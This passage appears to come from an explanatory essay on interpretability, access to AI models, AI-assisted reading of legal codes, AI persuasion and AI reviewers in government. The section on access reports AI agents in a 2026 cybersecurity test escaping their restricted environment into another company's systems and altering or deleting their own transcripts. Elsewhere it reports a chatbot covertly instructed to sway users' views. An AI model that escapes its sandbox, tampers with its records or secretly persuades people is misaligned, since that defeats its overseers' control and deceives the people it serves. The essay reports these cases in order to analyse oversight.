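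One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and cites OpenAI's similar concern about GPT-6 Astra. If models write out less of their reasoning, someone has to examine their internal computation. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents, including attacks by its models on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was responding to when it acted.

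The change of plan is encouraging for anyone who wants to investigate a particular incident soon, but less so for anyone who hoped scientists would soon be able to certify a government's model as fully understood. The day before Lindsey's update, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that researchers don't yet know much about how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

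### What the explanations leave out

The error term is small in the invented example above, but *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the unlabelled errors often carry a substantial share of the influence in these graphs, especially when the input is complex or unlike the training data. Complex or unusual claims are also the ones that most need explaining. If a tenant has three part-time jobs, a lodger and a disputed lease, much of the influence in the graph may come from points without a label.

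Coverage is also incomplete because the features come from text that researchers have collected, so a concept that is rare in that text may not get a feature. In addition, the method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces only some of a model's components, and does little to explain how the others determine which earlier words the model uses.

A graph can even predict the output correctly but misrepresent how the model produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The tracing method represented a chain of several steps as a set of direct connections. One cause was the pressure to use few features, which makes the graphs readable. The researchers also have preliminary evidence from real language models, where two versions of the method sometimes gave sharply different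 accounts of the same behaviour.

The missing step could be the one that makes refusing a claim unlawful. Suppose a model infers from a woman's postcode that she is probably an immigrant, and refuses her claim for that reason. A graph that connected the postcode directly to the refusal would correctly show that the postcode mattered, but would leave out the inference that made the decision discriminatory. A lawyer who saw the graph might think the model was only using out-of-date rent figures for the area.

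### The cost of each decision

Describing a model's internal states takes too much computation for routine use, because each description is about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. If a claim and the model's response to it totaled 4,000 tokens, describing every internal state at one depth would take about two million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for records longer than about ten thousand tokens.

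The system must also be trained for the model it describes. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips, or 576 chip-hours. A ministry could easily afford that once, but it couldn't afford to describe every decision in full. It could instead run probes, which take little compute, on every decision. It could then look more closely at the claims that people appealed and at a random sample of the rest, since people who don't suspect a problem won't appeal.

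### Who gets to look

These methods all require access to the model's weights, or at least to its internal states. Companies that sell the most capable models generally keep both secret. A claimant can't examine the model that refused her claim, and most regulators have no right to. The official who handles her file usually can't examine it either, because the office may only send text to a company's computers and receive text back. All three lack the access that was also missing for the team that failed to find the hidden objective.

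Even expert investigators whom a company invites in may not get to examine a model's internal computation. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about their report (Henry, 2026), the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

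The transcripts were a doubtful source because the agents had looked for ways to fake or delete their own records. METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry found no mention of interpretability or activations in METR's 91 pages, and concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That conclusion is slightly too simple. As Henry acknowledges, the Google DeepMind team had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that carry out long tasks, so the investigators, who didn't have full access, might not have learned much even with it.

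Governments can make access for independent experts a condition of buying a model, or use one whose weights are public. Anthropic has released its code and trained description systems for several models with public weights, so if a benefits office used one of them, a university could study it without asking permission. If the office had trained the model further on its own files, it would also have to share that version and make sure nobody could recover people's private details from it.

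The claimant wouldn't learn anything just because experts had access. Better interpretability could help an office find out why its model refused her claim. But if the office didn't tell her, the decision would, in Müller's terms, only have moved from standard to shallow opacity.

### One computation and a whole office

Müller argues that people currently need explainable AI to help the users of a system explain the decisions they based on it. To explain its decisions, a public office needs to know about much more than the model. Even if researchers traced a refusal completely, with no error term, and proved that the model refused the claim because the proof of rent was missing, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the claimant had sent the document and a clerk had lost it. They also wouldn't know who had decided that a missing document should lead to a refusal instead of a phone call,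 whether the official who signed the letter had read it, or how many other tenants had received the same letter.

Much of what went wrong in the earlier cases happened in places like these. Congress couldn't have used interpretability to learn which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs had cancelled, and Australia's Cabinet couldn't have used it to learn about the legal advice on Robodebt. When people pass work between many models in an institution, researchers could explain each model correctly and still miss a rule that arises only from the combination. One model might mark a file as incomplete, a second might give incomplete files a low priority, and a third might close any claim that had waited for 60 days. No model would contain a rule for refusing people whose documents the office had lost, but those people would still lose their benefit.

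## Using AI to inspect government

People have never had time to read most of what their governments write, and AI could read much of it for them. For example, if an agency closed tenants' claims because a document was missing, using AI to read all of those claims might reveal how many tenants said they had already sent it.

### Why courts check the paperwork

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make American government easier to understand. Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and tell who is responsible for it. By that measure, government was becoming less scrutable long before AI.

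Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulator, in 1887 because courts and state legislatures couldn't work out what a fair railway rate was. Judges couldn't assess the commission's economics either. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on a compromise. Judges would check whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence, and would otherwise leave its conclusions alone. Courts later took much the same approach to regulators' decisions on pollution, drugs and nuclear waste. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

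A judge who can't assess a model of how soot spreads can still check whether the agency followed procedure, for example by answering its critics. But agencies then write for the judge, so the procedure, which was meant to make up for people's lack of understanding, has become another thing they don't understand. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it explained the change in a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". A company with lawyers can work through that document, but most people with asthma can't.

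Caputo's proposal depends on AI making it cheap to read and test long records. Until now, the cost of overseeing government has grown at least as fast as government's complexity, but with AI it could grow more slowly than complexity does. Caputo accepts that this may not happen, in which case the extra documentation that Caputo wants from agencies that use AI would be another layer of paperwork.

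### What cheaper reading could change

When an agency proposes a rule, it could publish a chatbot that answers questions about the rule and cites the relevant passage in the record. A baker could ask whether the rule covers her ovens and get help turning a complaint into a comment that the agency would have to address. Software would then group the comments by issue. Fifty thousand copies of a form letter would show that people cared, but would not count as fifty thousand pieces of evidence.

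People who lost a benefit could get a letter about their own case instead of a standard form. In Caputo's example, a disability claimant learns what her medical evidence failed to establish, which jobs the agency thinks she can still do, and what she would need to show on appeal. Caputo says the letter must give the real reasons for the decision, which a language model's own account may not give. Appeals could also achieve more, because a correction to a shared system applies to every later case, while a court's correction of one caseworker's mistake may not stop other caseworkers from making it.

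Congress could question an agency's record directly. Members have small staffs and hundreds of subjects to follow, so they mostly wait for lobbyists and interest groups to raise the alarm. An important assumption can be as small as the discount rate, which sets how much a future benefit counts today:

> value today = future benefit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose a rule would cost $100 million now and prevent $300 million of harm in 30 years. That benefit is worth $124 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent but only $39 million at 7 percent, so whether the rule is worth its cost depends on the rate. A legislator can have a view on how much harm to the next generation should count without being an economist, but she has to know that somebody chose the rate. AI could find it in the record and redo the calculation with other rates. Caputo would leave the choice of rate to people,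 because an agency that let AI make it could pass off a political decision as a technical one.

AI could also summarise local government meetings and flag when a councillor changes position. In his talk *How AI Will Change Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that much local government in effect happens in secret because no journalists come.

### Searching a whole legal code

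In 2024 San Francisco voted on two rival plans to reduce its number of commissions. Nobody knew how many it had, and its codes and resolutions run to sixteen million words. In *Code Rot*, Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe searching these texts on behalf of the City Attorney's office with STARA, an AI legal research tool they had built. It found all 113 bodies on the office's own list and more than 30 others.

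They then searched for every report that the law required city departments to write, and found 528. The city's lawyers asked the departments about each requirement that could be changed. Some departments hadn't known about their reporting duties. The Planning Department found that it wasn't producing about half of its recurring reports, and knew of no complaints. A housing report it produced in 2023 had overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40 percent, and nobody had noticed. In July 2026 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 7–4 to delete or merge 174 of the 528 requirements.

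STARA gives a language model the text of each legal provision along with the structure of the law, such as definitions and cross-references. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, compares STARA with general research tools at listing federal crimes. The Justice Department tried to count federal crimes in the 1980s and gave up after two years.

| Tool | Provisions found | Share of results that were correct | Share of all the crimes that it found |
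|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Survey | 113 | 42% | 7.2% |

Someone who asked Gemini for the list would have got mostly genuine crimes, but couldn't have told from it that about six in seven crimes were missing. The comparison dates from 2025, and the general tools have probably improved since. The last column also needs caution, because a crime that nobody has ever listed can't count as missed.

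The same research group has since searched 500 million words of law from all 50 states. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) reports that 30 percent of California's ongoing reports may never have been completed. In Maryland, reading the required reports could take 14 weeks, a week longer than the legislature's session.

Similar projects by other governments have achieved less. Ohio credited an AI tool with helping it remove 2.2 million words and about 900 rules. Ho and colleagues found that 517 of those rules were for lottery games the state no longer ran, and the lottery commission presumably already knew they were obsolete. At the federal housing department, an AI tool misread regulations and flagged them as going beyond the law.

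San Francisco's project also raises the question of whether to abolish required reports, which are themselves a way to inspect government. Ho and colleagues reply that a report can't hold anyone to account if nobody reads it. That is a good answer when reading takes up staff time. But software that can find a forgotten duty in sixteen million words could probably also have checked the housing report's eviction figures against the city's other records. A city that abolishes reports because nobody reads them may be doing so just when software means that reading them takes less work.

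### Trusting the summary

One San Francisco supervisor admitted using AI to work through the 362-page ordinance before voting. The risk was modest, because lawyers and departments had already reviewed every item. A citizen who reads an AI summary of a new rule may have no such review to rely on. If she can't read the rule itself, she can't check the summary, and trusting it anyway is the kind of deference to a personal assistant that Danaher feared.

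Who runs the summariser matters a great deal. In Caputo's plan, the agency would provide the chatbot that explains its own proposal, and the chatbot could stress the benefits and play down the costs without saying anything false. Caputo suggests requiring the chatbot to present the best case for the alternatives, having an outside body sample its answers, and letting people sue if it is biased. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues more generally that AI in a democracy should strengthen individuals instead of automating the decisions of a central authority. For citizens, that would mean having a choice of summarisers, including some the government doesn't control.

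Links to the record help readers check whether the source supports a claim, but they don't help readers notice a cost that the summary left out, because it has no link.

### How far AI can move opinion

People are poor at noticing when an AI system tells them something false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political questions by text with either an AI model or a human. The humans included elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give a charity any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

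AI had the advantage because it supplied more information. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters coached for a rematch.

AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed, and the total number of claims predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. Most of the persuasion wore off, falling from an initial shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But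 if the public has only 60 days to comment on a rule, the comment period could end before the effect fades.

This kind of persuasion may not need an expensive model, so a lobby group or a government agency could afford it. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 people, which found that developers could train small, widely available models to persuade as well as the largest ones.

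Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of them got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure detected a slight effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points.

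One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. Even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40 percent of the group never saw the argument, and those who did changed their views only a little. Users also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by asking a chatbot the same questions over time, because hidden persuasion has to appear in its answers.

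Inspecting government differs from everyday use, however, because the citizen raises the subject herself and wants a full answer. A smaller test in the same project is closer to this situation. The researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present the topic either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion about five times as far as the hidden argument on basic income had, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

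The two studies therefore suggest different ways people can be misled. In an open argument, people know that someone is trying to persuade them but can't pick out the false claims, while people who get a slanted answer to their own question may not realise that they are reading an argument. Both studies measured opinions, so they can't show how many people would misunderstand a rule after reading a slanted summary of it.

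### Relying on a proof without following it

People can sometimes rely on an AI system's work without understanding it or trusting the system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer checked it.

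Checking such a proof is far simpler than finding it. Somebody writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then tests each step. The program doesn't need to recognise a good idea, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. The check is independent because anyone can rerun it or write another checker, without taking the agents' word for anything.

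People still have to understand what has been proved. A reader who overlooked the words "outside force" would believe something about undisturbed fluids that this proof doesn't establish. The check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true, so a mathematician can be certain of the result and still need months of work to understand it.

### How much of a benefit rule is exact

Parts of government could work in the same way. Under Australian benefit law, for example, the correct debt for someone the government had overpaid was

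> debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (benefit paid − benefit due on that fortnight's earnings)

If the government had been allowed to use only software that came with a proof that it gave this result for every possible pattern of earnings, Robodebt's averaging would have been rejected immediately, because the woman in the earlier example, who earned all her money before she claimed, owes nothing by this formula but A$2,600 by averaging. The public wouldn't have needed to read the software or trust the department, as long as people agreed that the formula matched the law.

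Other parts of a rule or a budget depend on facts and judgements that no proof can supply.

| | Software could check exactly | People have to find out or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit | The amount due for a given income, rent and household | Whether the income on file is hers; whether she and her lodger are a couple |
| Budget | Whether the totals add up and spending stays within approved limits | Whether the revenue forecast is realistic; whether a programme is worth its cost |

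The woman whose file contains somebody else's income would get no help from a proof. The software would calculate correctly from the wrong number.

Making a rule more exact can make it harder to understand. Schneier contrasts speed limits, which are precise, with laws against reckless driving, which need judgement. A legislature could define reckless driving as whatever a particular AI model labels reckless. Anyone with access to the model could confirm that it had labelled a driver reckless, but Schneier on Security describes the result as a law no human could ever understand. Ho and colleagues propose a trial of "computable statutes". Income limits and deadlines would suit such a trial, but a precise definition of "reasonable" would hand the judgement to whoever wrote it.

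### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

AI could also review the decisions that need judgement. Caputo points out that the alternative is often no review, since people can examine only a small share of the millions of decisions agencies make each year. But people would then depend on one AI system to check another, as Kulveit and colleagues expected, and interpretability methods can't yet show that the reviewer is sound. One precaution is to use reviewers from rival developers, who have no reason to hide each other's faults.

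The value of using several reviewers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and each of three reviewers misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only about one case. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, all three might miss 60 or more, and their agreement will make the office too confident.

Some overlap is likely, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. People also tend to make the same errors as each other. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight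 and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

An office can estimate how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap by planting refusals it knows are unlawful among the real ones and counting how many get past every reviewer. This works only for kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. Giving the reviewers different evidence also helps. Three models that read the same false payment record will probably all report that the tenant got her money, even if different companies made them. The office could instead give one reviewer the bank's records and have a person phone a random sample of tenants to ask whether they received the money.
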